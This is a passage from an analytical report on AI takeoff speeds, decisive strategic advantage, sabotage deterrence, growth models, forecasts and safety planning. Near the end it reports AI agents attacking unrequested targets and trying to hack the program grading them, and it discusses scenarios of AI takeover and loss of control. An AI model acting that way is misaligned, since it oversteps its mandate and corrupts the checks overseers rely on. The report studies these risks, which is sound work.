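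Aschenbrenner pointed out that Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. That is excellent against conventional missiles, but a defence against nuclear weapons would have to be far more reliable. Suppose a rival has 1,500 warheads, the attacker destroys 95% of them on the ground, and its defences stop 99% of the rest. On average, 0.75 warheads still get through. If each warhead's fate is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 53%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the attacker would have to stop all but about one warhead in 150,000. (These are original calculations.) The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to trust an untested plan. A superintelligence might find a more reliable method, but it would still have to convince whoever gives the order.

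A country that develops a technology first still has to build and deploy it. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, and the submarines that countries are building now would face sensors far better than their designers planned for. One possible route is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. No one has confirmed such a discovery, and even if someone made it, a navy would still have to manufacture the detectors and spread them across the oceans.

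Many of the security experts interviewed for the paper thought that adoption mattered more than the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a related argument that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply quickly. But if they doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for today's physical technology, a six-month lead would give the leader only about 1.4 times as many factories as its rival, which is far too small an advantage to build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

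### Sabotage before the advantage arrives

A rival that expects to be dominated can act before that happens. According to Pruet and colleagues, if AI's benefits grow gradually, the weaker side would lose more by attacking than by accepting second place. If the benefits arrive abruptly, it may prefer to attack while it still can.

A simple rule, original to this report, describes the choice. An attack is worthwhile to the rival if:

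chance that the attack works × chance of being dominated otherwise × harm of being dominated > harm from attacking

Suppose domination would be ten times as harmful to a rival as the consequences of attacking, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing it. The rival then has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. Rivals who find Aschenbrenner's claim more convincing therefore have more reason to try to prevent it from coming true.

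Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed this idea into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that wants a superintelligence for itself doesn't try to build one, because it expects its rivals to disable the project. The three writers said they were describing how major powers may soon behave, not recommending attacks.

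*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state might escalate its sabotage, from cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. The Allies similarly sabotaged Germany's nuclear work during the Second World War, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme.

Such deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can damage it. Both conditions are doubtful in a very fast takeoff. An intelligence explosion inside an existing data centre might look like ordinary business from outside. If it took three weeks, a rival government would have to notice it, agree on what it meant and act within that time.

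Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify two further weaknesses of sabotage. Destroying large data centres doesn't stop algorithms and chips from improving, so developers will eventually need less equipment to make the same progress. And if AI companies become very good at stopping hackers and spies, missiles may be the only effective threat left, which would make any mistake far more dangerous. Sabotage is therefore a serious obstacle to a visible takeoff lasting many months, but may do little to stop a secret one lasting weeks.

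### Breaking codes and computer networks

Cyberattacks avoid many of the delays that affect weapons, because software can be copied without building a factory. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Knowledge of such weaknesses could be valuable to an attacker.

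The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the affected methods. The companies promptly told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Someone who could secretly break a widely used method might read a rival government's messages or make malicious software look like a genuine update. The companies did not say their discoveries make either possible, but the example shows how a laboratory could have a strategically important ability that no public test reveals.

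Such an ability could also remain useful for much longer than the discoverer's lead lasts. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order from June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The deadlines for the most important systems are in 2030 and 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. An attacker who kept quiet about a weakness might therefore use it for years, even if another developer found it a few months later. The US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they have the means.

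But the same episode shows that such an advantage is hard to keep exclusive. Two companies made discoveries of this kind separately, so neither could count on being the only one. The post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, also offered a ready remedy. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in them and urged organisations to move faster.

That remedy may not be permanent. Most of the new standards rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and a few days earlier Anthropic had published theoretical results that it said reduced its long-term confidence in some of them. It added that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems and were unrelated to the weaknesses described in the joint statement.

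The companies went to the government, which suggests that a state would be more likely than a company to end up with a cyber advantage. The government publicly urged everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, which makes the discoveries less useful as weapons. It could instead have kept the discoveries secret and used them for spying.

Even a very successful hacker would be far from controlling the world. Victims can disconnect their systems, fall back on older equipment and retaliate by other means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. That record mostly predates models that can break into a well-secured test network on their own, so it may be a poor guide to future attacks. However, an attacker that wanted to dominate other nuclear powers would have to disable nearly all their weapons at once,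 which would require the same near-perfect reliability as an attack with missiles.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might not need to attack anyone if its economy became much larger than all the others combined. Suppose a leader produces *S* a year and grows at rate *g*, while the rest of the world produces *R* and grows at rate *h*. The leader's output equals everyone else's after:

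ln(*R*/*S*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years

The next table applies this formula, assuming the rest of the world grows at 3% a year. The country starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the share of the United States. The company starts with output of $100 billion a year in a world economy of $120 trillion.

| Leader's annual growth | Country equals the rest of the world | Country produces ten times as much as the rest | Company equals the rest of the world |
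|---|---|---|---|
| 3000% | About 4 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 100% | 20 months | 5 years | 11 years |
| 30% | 4.7 years | 15 years | 30 years |

At 3000% annual growth, the country could overtake everyone else before most governments had agreed on a response. At 30%, it would need almost five years, during which others could copy its technology, restrict its imports or form an alliance. The company would need two years even at 3000%, and its government would surely notice long before then.

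The result also changes if the rest of the world eventually copies the leader. Suppose everyone else starts growing at the leader's rate after six months. At 3000% growth, the leading country's share of world output has by then risen from 25% to 65%, and it stays there. At 30% growth, it has risen only to 27%. Whether the leader can become dominant through economic growth therefore depends heavily on how fast it grows, unless it can also stop others from copying it.

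The leader-and-follower model in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, compares two blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, their stock of chips and other hardware, and their capital. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have faded, two equations describe the main feedback:

Change in quality gap = −*a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap

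Change in use gap = *c* × quality gap − *d* × use gap

Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means the two are equal. Copying closes the quality gap at rate *a*, and slower adopters catch up at rate *d*. The gaps widen through *b*, which measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and *c*, which measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

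If *a* is positive, the gaps widen when *b* × *c* is greater than *a* × *d*. For example, suppose each gap would shrink by about 20% a year on its own, so *a* and *d* are 0.2 and their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away.

Sytsma describes two broad paths to a lasting advantage. In the first, an intelligence explosion makes *a* negative, so the quality gap grows by itself. In the second, the leader extends its lead by spending its higher income on chips, even while rivals copy the technology.

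The simulations give very different results for the two pathways. Sytsma drew the self-improvement term, which is −*a* in the equations above, at random between −0.30 and 0.50. About five-eighths of the 4,000 runs therefore assume an intelligence explosion from the start. The table combines the published counts with this report's estimate of the number of runs of each type.

| Result | Runs with an intelligence explosion | Runs without one |
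|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years | 1,942 (about 78%) | 82 (about 5%) |
| Share of those cases that moderate restrictions on the leader prevent | 6% | 68% |
| Share of those cases that strong restrictions prevent | 12% | 93% |

Once the leader's income reaches five times the follower's, the restrictions limit the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. They work well against the slower pathway but poorly against an intelligence explosion. About half of all runs reach a hundredfold gap, but that share depends mostly on how often Sytsma assumed an explosion. The 5% figure is more relevant to someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely.

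The upper limit of 0.50 is also a guess. It assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider technology gap, and that the follower cannot copy a quarter of the resulting advantage. The follower's ability to copy therefore affects even the explosive runs.

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't imply that the leader can compel others by force. For example, North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the US economy, a far larger gap than the one in the simulations, but its nuclear weapons still make an American invasion extremely dangerous.

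The gap could eventually matter militarily, because wealth pays for weapons. If the leader had 100 times the follower's income and spent 10% of it on weapons, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year. The follower might find it hard to maintain a working deterrent against that. But such a gap takes about ten years to open in the typical run, so this is a slower version of the military route and gives the follower more chances to interfere.

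### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic weapons is one good historical test of whether a country with a dramatic technological lead will turn it into lasting control. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, the United States had both the world's largest economy and its only atomic weapons.

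The United States did not use its atomic bombs to dominate the world or even to preserve its monopoly on them. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Some people wanted to go further, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused to cooperate. The US government didn't follow that advice. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

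One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. According to official US figures, it had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The early bombs needed large teams to assemble them, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. The stockpile roughly tripled every year on average, but from a base of only two bombs.

American planners also doubted that the bombs would win a war. In 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. But it did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to leave the Soviet army unable to advance into Western Europe.

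There were political and moral reasons too. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and a surprise attack on a recent ally would have horrified many Americans. Officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. The Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists built one sooner, partly because spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given them details of the American design.

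These reasons closely match those Bostrom gave for why a human organisation might not seize control. They also support the objection that a new weapon has to exist in large numbers before it becomes decisive. Theft also shortened the lead but did not remove it, because the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

Unlike atomic bombs, a superintelligence might be able to design better weapons and build more of them. If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it did in the 1940s, four years of progress would take about five months, which is about as long as some current AI leads. But domination is harder now than it was then, because today's major powers could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not yet have.

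American restraint is also weak evidence of what others would do with a monopoly. Stalin might have used one differently, and an AI might not share any of the moral or political concerns that restrained American leaders. A single case can show that a large technological lead doesn't automatically produce domination, but not how often those with such a lead would use it to dominate.

### Whether the advantage is less likely than racers assume

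Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use many of these obstacles in their case against racing to build AGI. They define AGI more strictly than this report does, as a system at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They argue that the first developer is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than supporters of a race assume.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. They think the leader may need to be many levels ahead to have power over its rivals, for instance at level 30 while the rivals are at level 15. People who want to race seem to imagine instead that one particular level will give its owner power over everyone on the level below.

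A decisive lead would be hard to gain because rivals could steal the leader's model. One framework sorts defences into five security levels, and only the highest can keep out a well-resourced state that makes the theft a top priority. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they could not reach four or five within a few months. Rivals could also sabotage the leader's work, and the leader would still need time to manufacture weapons.

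The best reply is that these obstacles take time to work, and an intelligence explosion could leave rivals with very little of it. A six-month lead puts the leader only six levels ahead if each level takes a month, but more than 15 ahead if each takes less than about 12 days. A stolen model would soon be out of date unless the rival could use it to start its own explosion. At 12 days per level, a government that took two months to agree on sabotage would fall another five levels behind.

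Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rush would make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no company or state would hold the advantage. This is a strong argument against expecting a *human* winner, but a much weaker one against expecting domination in general, because the AI itself might hold the advantage and would not need to win over the officials and soldiers a state depends on.

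For an explosion to give the first AGI's builders a decisive advantage, it has to be fast enough that rivals can't steal the technology or stop the project, but the builders must still understand and control what they have made. If the advantage depends on large numbers of new weapons or factories, the leader must also keep both its lead and its control of the AI until it has built them.

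## Combining the judgments into a probability

The probability of the whole fast takeoff picture is:

P(all three claims) = P(small prior impact) × P(growth jump, given small prior impact) × P(decisive advantage, given both)

Suppose someone puts these at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The product is 0.063, so the whole picture has about a 6% chance of being true. These numbers are illustrative, but each has some support. World growth is still a little over 3% while AI's abilities climb quickly, which favours a small prior impact. Slow construction and weak links make a growth jump difficult, and short leads and nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage difficult. A growth jump here means a takeoff that is fast by Christiano's doubling test. If growth must actually reach 3000%, the second number should be much smaller.

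The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 for the three claims give 22.5%, while 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.5%. Two people who differ by 40 percentage points on each claim can therefore differ by a factor of 45 on the combined probability.

Christiano's alternative accounts for only part of the remaining 94% in the first example. There is a 30% chance that pre-AGI systems transform the world first, a 49% chance that they don't and growth never jumps, and a 15% chance that they don't and growth jumps but the first builder gains no decisive advantage.

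Christiano's alternative also depends on several conditions. For world output to complete a four-year doubling first, AI has to become useful enough to double output, companies have to use it, governments have to let them, and superintelligence must not arrive until some years after AI becomes that useful. People on the fast side of the 2021 debate used a similar list to argue that slow takeoff was the unlikely outcome. Almost any detailed scenario looks improbable when broken into enough steps, so it is only fair to break down both sides' scenarios.

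### When the claims share a cause

The formula works only if the second and third numbers are conditional on the earlier claims being true. Most people find it easier to judge each claim by itself, but they then have to consider what causes the claims share. The most important shared cause is probably a strong research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research enough to keep the acceleration going. Such a loop would leave pre-AGI systems little time to change the world. It would also make a growth jump more likely and turn a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability.

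The next table, also an illustration, assumes that a strong loop and a weak one are equally likely and that the three claims are otherwise independent.

| | Strong loop | Weak loop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prior impact | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Growth jump | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Decisive advantage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three claims | 22.5% | 0.5% | 11.5% |

The averages are still 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, but the chance that all three claims are true is 11.5%, almost twice the 6% from multiplying the averages. If the first two claims are true, there is a 90% chance that the loop is strong, which raises the chance of a decisive advantage from 30% to 46%.

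The probability of the whole scenario now depends mostly on how likely a strong loop is. It is about 5% if a strong loop has a 20% chance, and 18% if it has an 80% chance.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that a single quantity lies behind a huge range of disagreements about AI. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that physical technology would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of the world's scientists and engineers. A six-month lead in AI would hardly matter if AI only kept research going at its present pace, but if that lead became centuries in weapons, the leader could probably impose its will on everyone else. Because the quantity concerns physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, a strong loop in AI research, which mainly improves software, would not be enough by itself.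 AI would also have to get through physical experiments and construction quickly.

Some causes push the claims in opposite directions. Strict regulation makes a small prior impact more likely, but it may also prevent a growth jump. A very strong loop makes it harder for the builders to control their AI. Suppose the 0.5 for a decisive advantage under a strong loop covers both the builders and their AI, and the builders lose control in half of those cases. The builders' own chance is then 0.25, and the probability of the whole picture falls from 11.5% back to about 6%. The chance that either the builders or their AI dominates after a growth jump has not changed, so the lower number is no reason to worry less about AI itself.

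### Common errors

Forecasters can easily make the mistake of multiplying the probabilities of the claims as if the claims were independent. A forecaster is treating them as independent if their probability of a decisive advantage would stay the same after news that growth had jumped. If the claims have separate probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, depending on how they overlap.

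Another easy mistake is to change the definition of AGI partway through the argument. Cotra thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version, which exaggerates the time they expect between AGI and superintelligence. A mild AGI arrives sooner, so pre-AGI systems have less time to change the world before it, but it is also less able to transform growth or win a war. Suppose the three numbers are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for a mild AGI, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 for a demanding one. The probability of the whole picture is then 0.9% under the mild definition and 9.6% under the demanding one. Someone who takes the first number from the mild definition and the other two from the demanding one gets 14.4%, which is too high for either. The sign of this error is that the AGI becomes more capable from one step of the argument to the next.

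A short timeline does not by itself show that there will be a jump. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, published several extrapolations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In one, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 even if progress gets no faster than it is now. Such a short timeline supports the prior-impact claim, because earlier systems have so little time to spread, but the other two claims need separate evidence because progress could still be steady.

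People also mistake a capability takeoff for an economic one, for example by using a probability of superintelligence as the probability of explosive growth. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) separates three predictions that often go together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then quickly transform the world. Each combines a claim about what will happen with a claim about how fast, so someone can accept the first two predictions and still doubt the speed of the third.

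Vague language about growth makes this worse. Moll and Imas quote the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s, and treat this as a forecast of 100% growth a year. But the quoted words would also fit two doublings over the decade, or about 15% growth a year.

### What forecasters have predicted

In 2021 Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff by the doubling test, but only 10% to 20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined. He thought it about as likely that there would be no dramatic acceleration at all.

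The AI Futures Project began with a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes in detail how AI might go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took it as a prediction for that year. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median dates were somewhat later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

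The group's forecasts then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful for software engineering that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change in August.

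The November update made a much larger change, mainly because METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which puts its contribution five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers working alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

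The group's simple extrapolations mostly put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. That date deserves little weight, because three months earlier even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, and the group hasn't worked out why the model was wrong. Several of the simple extrapolations are better evidence because they don't depend on the model.

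Christiano gave his latest forecast in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers move as fast as they can.

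Later that month Kokotajlo discussed the same questions with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the growth model with the 30% threshold. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 50%, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. They disagree mostly about the research loop. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep accelerating research through many rounds of improvement on a fixed supply of chips, for instance by making ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks that companies will more likely than not fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Both think a 20% chance is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

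| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano | One-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it | About 30% |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Most likely year, but medians were later |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | 50% |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely |
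| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| 16 November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if development does not slow | About 1 in 3 |
| 27 November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| 27 November 2026 | Erdil | The same | About 20% |

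Only the 2021 forecast concerns economic output. The others are about AI's abilities, so none of them can be used as a probability for the growth claim or the advantage claim. Christiano's two numbers are similar, but they are for different questions, so the similarity doesn't show that his view has stayed the same since 2021.

Some of the forecasts also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Someone who accepts Christiano's one in three, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out superintelligence within the year, would multiply one third by 75% and get an overall probability of 25%.

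The November forecasts aren't independent either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes both the AI Futures Project's update and Christiano's new predictions as responses to METR's report. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several forecasts would be too high at once. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks people should have drawn many of these conclusions months earlier from what the companies were already reporting.

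### Superintelligence within a year and the doubling test

If superintelligence arrived within a year, takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's definition. This is an inference from that definition and current growth, and he did not say it in the interview.

World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If growth is still ordinary when superintelligence arrives, output must then grow at intermediate rates for some time for a four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling begins. An original calculation gives the growth needed during that period for takeoff to count as slow, assuming that superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and that the world economy grows as the IMF expects until then.

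| Time from superintelligence to the start of the first one-year doubling | Average annual growth needed in between |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 81% |
| 2 years | 37% |
| 3 years | 25% |
| 4 years | 19% |

If superintelligence quickly led to a one-year doubling, a slow takeoff would be almost impossible. Christiano has long expected very powerful AI to make output grow much faster, which also suggests a fast takeoff. Someone who accepts his one-in-three estimate, and thinks there is a 70% chance that a one-year doubling would begin too soon for a slow takeoff, gets about a 23% chance of a fast takeoff from the coming year alone.

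Physical bottlenecks could change the result. If a shortage of factories and robots held growth at 25% to 40% for two or three years, takeoff would count as slow. If output never doubled within a year, the test would have no result. But the years of intermediate growth would come after superintelligence, too late to serve as a warning. Christiano's larger claim, that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world already changing very fast, would then be wrong even if takeoff counted as slow under the test.

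A delay of a year or two wouldn't make a four-year doubling of world output much more likely. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If Christiano's one year stretched to three in the same way, superintelligence would arrive near the end of 2029. World output would have to grow by an average of 19% a year from the start of 2026 to double by then. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US growth reaches only about 15%, and only in the last year.

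A fast takeoff wouldn't prove that AI's abilities had jumped. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains, AI starts as a small part of the economy, so it can grow steadily for years with hardly any effect on total output. By the time the effect is large, AI may be close to transforming everything.

### Signs to watch in 2027

An observation should change these probabilities only if it is more likely under one view than under another. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. An observation four times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if one isn't would raise the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%, which is close to Kokotajlo's view. In the earlier example with a shared cause, equally strong evidence for a strong loop would raise the probability of the loop from 50% to 80%, and the probability of the whole picture from 11.5% to 18%.

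People who start with very different probabilities will keep disagreeing for some time, since the same evidence raises a 1% estimate to only 4%. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) observes that the two groups still disagree widely about AI's effects even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the reason.

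Impressive results are weak evidence when both sides expect them. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These results would hardly help to decide between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Companies buying robots in large numbers would be more informative, because, as Cotra points out, changes in the physical world start to appear *before* AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work in a slow takeoff.

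AI companies' revenue may already be evidence for the prior-impact claim. In the interview with Christiano, Patel asked why their revenue growth is slowing if the pace of AI progress has doubled.

The last table gives the likely effect of various observations by the end of 2027, if other things stay roughly as they are.

| Observation | Prior-impact claim | Growth claim | Advantage claim |
|---|---|---|---|
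| AI progress at the leading companies keeps speeding up, while their staff and chips grow at the usual rate | Raises | Raises somewhat | Raises |
| The pace levels off at about twice the old rate, even though researchers use AI more | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |
| AI takes over nearly all AI research while world growth is still 3% to 4% | Raises strongly | Raises | Raises somewhat |
| World growth passes 5%, clearly because people are using AI and not because companies are building data centres | Lowers strongly | Lowers | Little effect |
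| AI companies' revenue growth keeps slowing while their models improve quickly | Raises | Little effect | Little effect |
| Companies start using general-purpose robots in large numbers | Lowers | Unclear, since explosive growth becomes more likely but so does a gradual climb towards it | Little effect |
| The second developer needs a year or more to match the first one's best internal model | Little effect | Little effect | Raises |
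| A rival steals the weights of a leading model and puts them to use | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers |
| Developers agree to a long slowdown | Lowers, because existing systems have time to spread | Lowers somewhat | Lowers if the leader slows down and its rivals don't |

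## Choosing safety plans under uncertainty about takeoff

### What each claim would do to a plan

If AI systems built before AGI change the world little, most people will have no particular reason to worry until AGI arrives. A forum post, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, argues that in a fast takeoff, the risk of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it already does. Most research on alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend, would then come from people who want to prevent a catastrophe. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems would appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, so companies would have commercial reasons to solve them.

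But warnings can come without a large economic effect. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei (2026) cited this incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already called on the US government in July to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. World economic growth was still a little over 3%. Someone who accepts the prior-impact claim should therefore expect warnings to be weak and scattered, but not necessarily absent.

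A rapid rise in ability leaves little time to learn from weaker systems. Suppose a safety team needs six months to study a new model and develop a defence. At the ordinary pace of progress, the newest model will by then be six months ahead of the one the team studied. At ten times that pace, it will be ahead by five years of ordinary progress, and the defence may be useless.

If the first builder gains a decisive advantage, one project's mistake or ambition may decide the outcome for everyone. It then matters a great deal who runs the project, who can overrule them and whether outsiders can see what they are doing. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), co-written by Geoffrey Hinton and many others, warns that such a lead could severely weaken the checks and balances between states, companies and branches of government.

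### Dangers that a slower takeoff adds

In a fast takeoff, the first safe AI only has to stop anyone from building an unsafe one, and its strongest opponents are human. In a slow takeoff, it has to compete with unsafe systems that are already in use. If safety precautions make an AI slower or more expensive, its owners will be tempted to drop them.

Having many developers also raises the chance that at least one loses control of its AI. If five developers each have an independent 5% risk of losing control, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them does. In a fast takeoff, only the first developer's 5% risk would matter.

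Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two more dangers that fit a slow takeoff well. Rapid advances could disrupt one part of society after another until the damage is too great to repair. People could also gradually hand decisions over to AI until they had no real control, because anyone who refused would fall behind. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

Christiano argued that some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. The real world will be messier than either scenario, so he put more hope in a plan that works in several simple scenarios than in a collection of plans that each work in one.

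Individual researchers might still specialise. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recommended pushing the world towards a slow takeoff but aiming safety research at a fast one. Researchers will do much less safety work in a fast takeoff, so each extra piece should make a larger difference. Suppose they do 1,000 years of work in a fast takeoff and 10,000 in a slow one, and that the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total. The fast case is the better target if its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. This assumes that today's research is equally relevant to both, which is doubtful if a sudden takeoff would come from an unfamiliar kind of AI.

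### Racing to be first

The argument for racing is that if the first country to build AGI can dominate the others, a democracy should want to build it before a dictatorship does. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. Supporters of racing also point out that AGI could cure diseases sooner, and that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones.

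Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The middle column of the table gives their payoffs, which are meant only to rank the outcomes. The last column, an original extension, assumes that a catastrophe would be worth −10 to both countries and that its probability is 10% if one country races and 20% if both do.

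| What the two countries do | Payoffs in the racers' view | Payoffs with a risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.6 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −0.4 each |

With the added risk, racing is no longer always the better choice. A country does best by making the same choice as its rival. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its rival's choice.

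*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would create three dangers: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI.

At most one side can win the race, and it may not be the United States. Supporters of racing can reply that this is a reason to go faster. That reply works only if China would race anyway, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. The strong Chinese models of 2026 show that Chinese companies are competing hard, but they are much weaker evidence of the government's intentions.

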